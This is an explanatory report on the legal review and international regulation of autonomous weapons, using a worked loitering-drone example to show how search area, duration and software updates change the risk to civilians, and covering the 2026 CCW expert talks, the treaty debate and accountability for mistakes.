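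It is less clear when a state should repeat the review. Article 36 covers a new "method" of warfare, so a new use of an old weapon could require another review, but the article does not define how new the method must be. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects the Geneva experts had left unsettled. The United States wanted more time to discuss when and how states should review modifications.

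### One drone with three limits

A user might launch a drone that searches for self-propelled guns and attacks one without further approval, but limit it to that type of target, an area of 20 square kilometres and a search of 30 minutes. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the British campaigning group Article 36, named after the law on weapons reviews, explains why such limits are needed. The drone's sensor processing, rather than the user, settles the exact target, time and place of the attack, so the limits determine what the drone may encounter after launch.

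Suppose that there are ten guns in the area, the software recognises nine of them, and it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a gun. Twenty civilian vehicles are parked in the area, and another enters by road every minute, so the drone may see 50 in half an hour. On average, it will match 9 guns and 50/500 = 0.1 civilian vehicles. If it attacks the first match, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is roughly

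0.1 / (9 + 0.1) ≈ 1 per cent.

If the user triples the area and lets the drone search for two hours, it may see 180 civilian vehicles. The chance of a wrongful attack then rises to nearly 4 per cent, even though the software is just as accurate.

An army can apply each limit through the drone's design or through orders:

| Limit | By design | By orders |
|---|---|---|
| Only self-propelled guns | The software recognises nothing else as a target | Crews launch only where scouts have seen guns and no similar vehicles |
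| 20 square kilometres | A map on board blocks attacks outside the area | Crews launch from a place where nothing else is within range |
| 30 minutes | A timer disarms the warhead | Crews load a battery that lasts only that long |

A design limit works even if the crew is tired or the radio link fails. But the map on board depends on the drone's navigation, and if jamming shifts the drone's estimated position by a kilometre, the permitted area shifts by a kilometre too. Orders are easier to adapt to a particular place, but crews may misunderstand or ignore them. Design limits and orders also have to fit together, which they did not when a Patriot crew readied its launcher in 2003.

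### When the guns move

Suppose the enemy learns about the drones and moves its guns into a nearby town. The drones stay in their permitted area, find nothing and disarm themselves, so the limit protects the town. But the drones are no longer useful, and their owner may be tempted to include the town in the next search area.

If the town contains 2,000 civilian vehicles, the software will match four of them on average, and the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle rises to 4/13, or about 31 per cent, even though the target type, the size of the area and the time limit have not changed. A rule that governed only the drone's design would not cover this change, but one that required a new review for new surroundings would, provided that somebody told the reviewers the surroundings had changed.

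The guns might instead stop beside a line of refugees inside the original area. The drone would then attack a lawful type of target, but might kill many people near it. Commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. They must call off an attack if they learn that the harm would be excessive, but they can't call off a drone that has lost its link.

A shorter search would help. If the refugees are 5 kilometres from the guns and the guns move at 30 kilometres an hour, the two could meet ten minutes after a scout last looked. A drone that takes six minutes to arrive should search for only four, unless someone keeps watching and can stop it. The right limit depends on how fast the enemy can move, which the designer of the timer could not have known. The designer can make the limit adjustable, and the commander then has to set it.

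### When an update adds a target

Suppose next that an update makes the software attack military trucks as well as guns. Trucks look more like civilian vehicles, so the software now misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 50 as a target. In the original area, it will misidentify an average of one civilian vehicle instead of 0.1. If the commander doesn't know about the update, the same orders may produce a different attack.

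ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning targets such as tanks and self-propelled guns, whose status does not depend on how the enemy is using them at the time. This would exclude a civilian truck, which becomes a lawful target when it carries ammunition and may stop being one after it unloads. The rule would therefore greatly restrict weapons meant to attack supplies. It would not address the risk to a hospital when a tank is parked outside.

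An update that adds trucks to a weapon's targets should require a new legal review, because it changes what the weapon attacks, but one that corrects a fault in the battery gauge should not. Most updates fall somewhere between these, and it would be hard to review each one fully at the pace weapons are changing in Ukraine. Reviewers could approve a range of uses in advance, specifying the targets, a maximum error rate and the kinds of surroundings in which testers measured the error rate. An update would then need only a test, as long as the weapon stayed within that range.

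To be 95 per cent confident that the software misidentifies fewer than one civilian vehicle in 500, testers must show it about 1,500 of them without it making a mistake. The vehicles must also resemble those at the front. If the enemy has started disguising its guns as lorries and engineers have retrained the software to recognise the disguise, testing it on older pictures of lorries may give a false result.

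### Control or command

Article 36 popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became the main slogan of those who wanted new rules, but it still has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* draws on earlier surveys of the term to list four features that most versions share. Operators need training and clear information. They must be able to intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening. The weapon must behave predictably and reliably. A system of accountability must cover the weapon from design to disposal.

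The drone in the example could meet three of these conditions. Whether it meets the condition on intervention depends on when intervention must be possible, because the crew can change the search area before launch but may be unable to do anything afterwards. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* shows the Geneva experts discussing this problem in 2025. By then they used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and their chair asked whether people could sometimes exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

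*Meaningful Human Command* proposes replacing control with command. Its four contributors, three from Australian universities and one from RAND Australia, argue that it makes little sense to buy an autonomous machine and then supervise each of its actions. Constant supervision slows the machine and requires a link that the enemy can jam. Their model is mission command, which the Prussian army developed in the nineteenth century and NATO has adopted. A commander sets the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves the method to subordinates. A machine would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent.

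This describes well what happens when a crew launches a drone that may lose its link. But mission command works because subordinates understand why they are doing something. A lieutenant ordered to destroy guns so that a town can be evacuated will probably hold his fire if the guns are next to the evacuees, but a drone will do so only if somebody has programmed it to recognise that situation. *Meaningful Human Command* itself reports an assessment that mutual trust does not apply to machines and that shared understanding, intent and initiative apply only in part.

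The proposal also defines control narrowly, as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. If control includes setting the target type, area and duration in advance, the two ideas have much in common. Both then require the commander to know enough to choose good limits, and changing the term does not remove that requirement.

### What the experts agreed in September

A group of government experts had been working on autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2017. In 2023 its members were given three years to agree on "elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of new rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The group adopted its report, dated 4 September 2026, after its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed stopping the clock so that the talks could run into the night.

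The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description. The group had rejected proposals to define these weapons by their main function or their designer's purpose. The description therefore covers a drone that can hunt for its own targets, even if its makers intended it mainly for something else.

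The chair also explained who selects the target when people choose a group of targets. People select it if they pick out a particular formation, but the machine selects it if they name only a class, such as tanks, and leave the choice of which tanks to attack to the machine. The drones described earlier would move from the first case to the second in flight, because their target formation of tanks scatters before they arrive. Under the chair's reading, drones able to make that switch should count as autonomous from the start.

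Lundgren and Wood object that this description also covers many weapons designed to attack only equipment, since debris from a destroyed target can fall on an inhabited area and kill people. Article 36 had wanted to drop the word "lethal" because killing is an effect of a weapon rather than a property of it. These are fair criticisms of the wording, but a broad description does less harm if the rules that follow treat different weapons differently.

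The rest of the text mostly concerns how people use the weapons. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the text confirms that the law of war applies, rules out weapons that cannot comply with it, and requires human judgement and control. States should also reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life, and people must be able to understand its use and expected effects. Other measures cover responsibility. Italy's delegate said people could exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly, which would allow limits that a crew sets before launch.

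Several stronger provisions were cut late in the talks. On 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed a paragraph that, by Austria's account, dealt with manufacturing and other matters. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. The same day, Armenia's delegate welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and bias. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer mentioned reliability, predictability, explainability, traceability, ethics, or design and development. It says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes.

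The loss of the predictability and reliability requirements matters for the drone's commander, who cannot choose a safe area or time limit without knowing how often the software makes mistakes and where. The remaining requirement, that people can understand a weapon's use and effects, partly overlaps with them but gives designers less guidance. France also noted that there were no limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters. If the drone could extend its own search time, the commander's 30-minute limit would no longer constrain it.

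### Two more years of talks

CCW members met again in Geneva from 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters. CCW decisions require consensus, so a single member can block them.

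The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's Swiss president as saying they settled on "develop" instead.

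Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing law leaves too much to each government. Austria's delegate warned in September that many national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a negotiating mandate would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also warns of unlawful killing, biased algorithms and nobody being held to account. It argues that states should act before these weapons become established in military practice.

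Russia's delegate said in September that the law of war already applies in full and that he saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form. He also claimed, without giving figures, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States praised the September text and asked for more work on how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, says that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. India supported further talks but did not want rules to hold back legitimate research or stigmatise the technology.

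The Red Cross objects to autonomous weapons on legal and moral grounds. The weapons are hard to predict and their effects hard to limit, which makes it difficult for users to protect civilians as the law requires. Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric also called autonomous targeting morally repugnant, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. This moral objection would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

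Existing law forbids attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine selects the target, so Russia is right that there is no legal vacuum. But in the drone example, the general rules do not specify how long a search may last or when an update needs a review. A treaty could set a common minimum standard, though governments would find it hard to check one another's compliance, because an update can let a drone that needed a person to confirm each target one day attack alone the next. A ban on targeting people would be a clearer rule, but inspectors would face the same difficulty.

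Support for a treaty is wide, but the counts measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, including 70 CCW members, a majority. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 during the November conference. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Ukraine supported a protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua, although it was using AI-guided drones in its own defence.

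Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where a single state cannot block a decision. Governments similarly agreed a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW in 1997. They got a stronger treaty, but the United States and Russia never joined it. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks on autonomous weapons in this way.

### Who answers for a mistake

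Suppose the updated drone destroys a civilian truck. The engineer added trucks to the target list because the army asked for them. The lawyer had approved the earlier version. The commander chose an area where scouts had seen guns, and the operator launched the drone as ordered. Each controlled part of the attack, and each may have acted reasonably on the information available.

*Meaningful Human Command* rejects the idea of a "responsibility gap" because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. The paper is right that people caused the attack. But to convict someone of a war crime, a court generally has to prove that he intended the harm, knew it would follow or, under some laws, was reckless. If the attack resulted from a series of small misunderstandings, there may be nobody who meets that test.

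The state is still responsible for what its forces do. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* records a principle from earlier in the Geneva talks, that the law places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals rather than on machines. State responsibility may secure compensation for the lorry's owner, but it doesn't settle whom the army should discipline or what it should fix. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation defended the idea of human control partly because it helps establish who is legally responsible for a violation.

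An army could make this easier by making someone responsible for each assumption before the drone flies. The supplier would answer for the error rate it reported, and the reviewer for the conditions in which he approved the drone. The commander would answer for whether present conditions matched those, and the operator for entering the right limits. Investigators would also need a record of the software version, search area and time limit for every flight. The crew can store this record before launch, so that it survives even if the drone is destroyed. If the software then made mistakes far more often than the supplier had reported, investigators would know to start with the supplier.

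Suppliers may resist giving buyers enough information to review a weapon. Türkiye stated for the record in September that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data. A state that buys a foreign weapon may therefore have to review software it cannot inspect. It can still test how the weapon behaves, but tests measure errors only in the conditions tried.

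A supplier can also restrict the use of its product by contract or in the software itself. A contract may forbid attacks without human approval, but the supplier will rarely learn what an army does on a secret mission. A software restriction works even when the supplier doesn't know how the product is being used, but it may stop the product working when the user needs it, as a content filter did to one model in Scale AI's test of military analysis. Governments can reasonably object to a company deciding which lawful operations they may carry out. But the company may know better than its customer where the software is likely to fail, and the customer has good reason to want to know this before signing.

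In a 2026 briefing note published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute identifies procurement as the stage when armies specify how people and machines will work together, carry out legal reviews and check that a system is safe. A purchase contract could require the supplier to report the error rates for each update and the targets it adds. It could also keep an update from the front until the commander who will use it has received that information.
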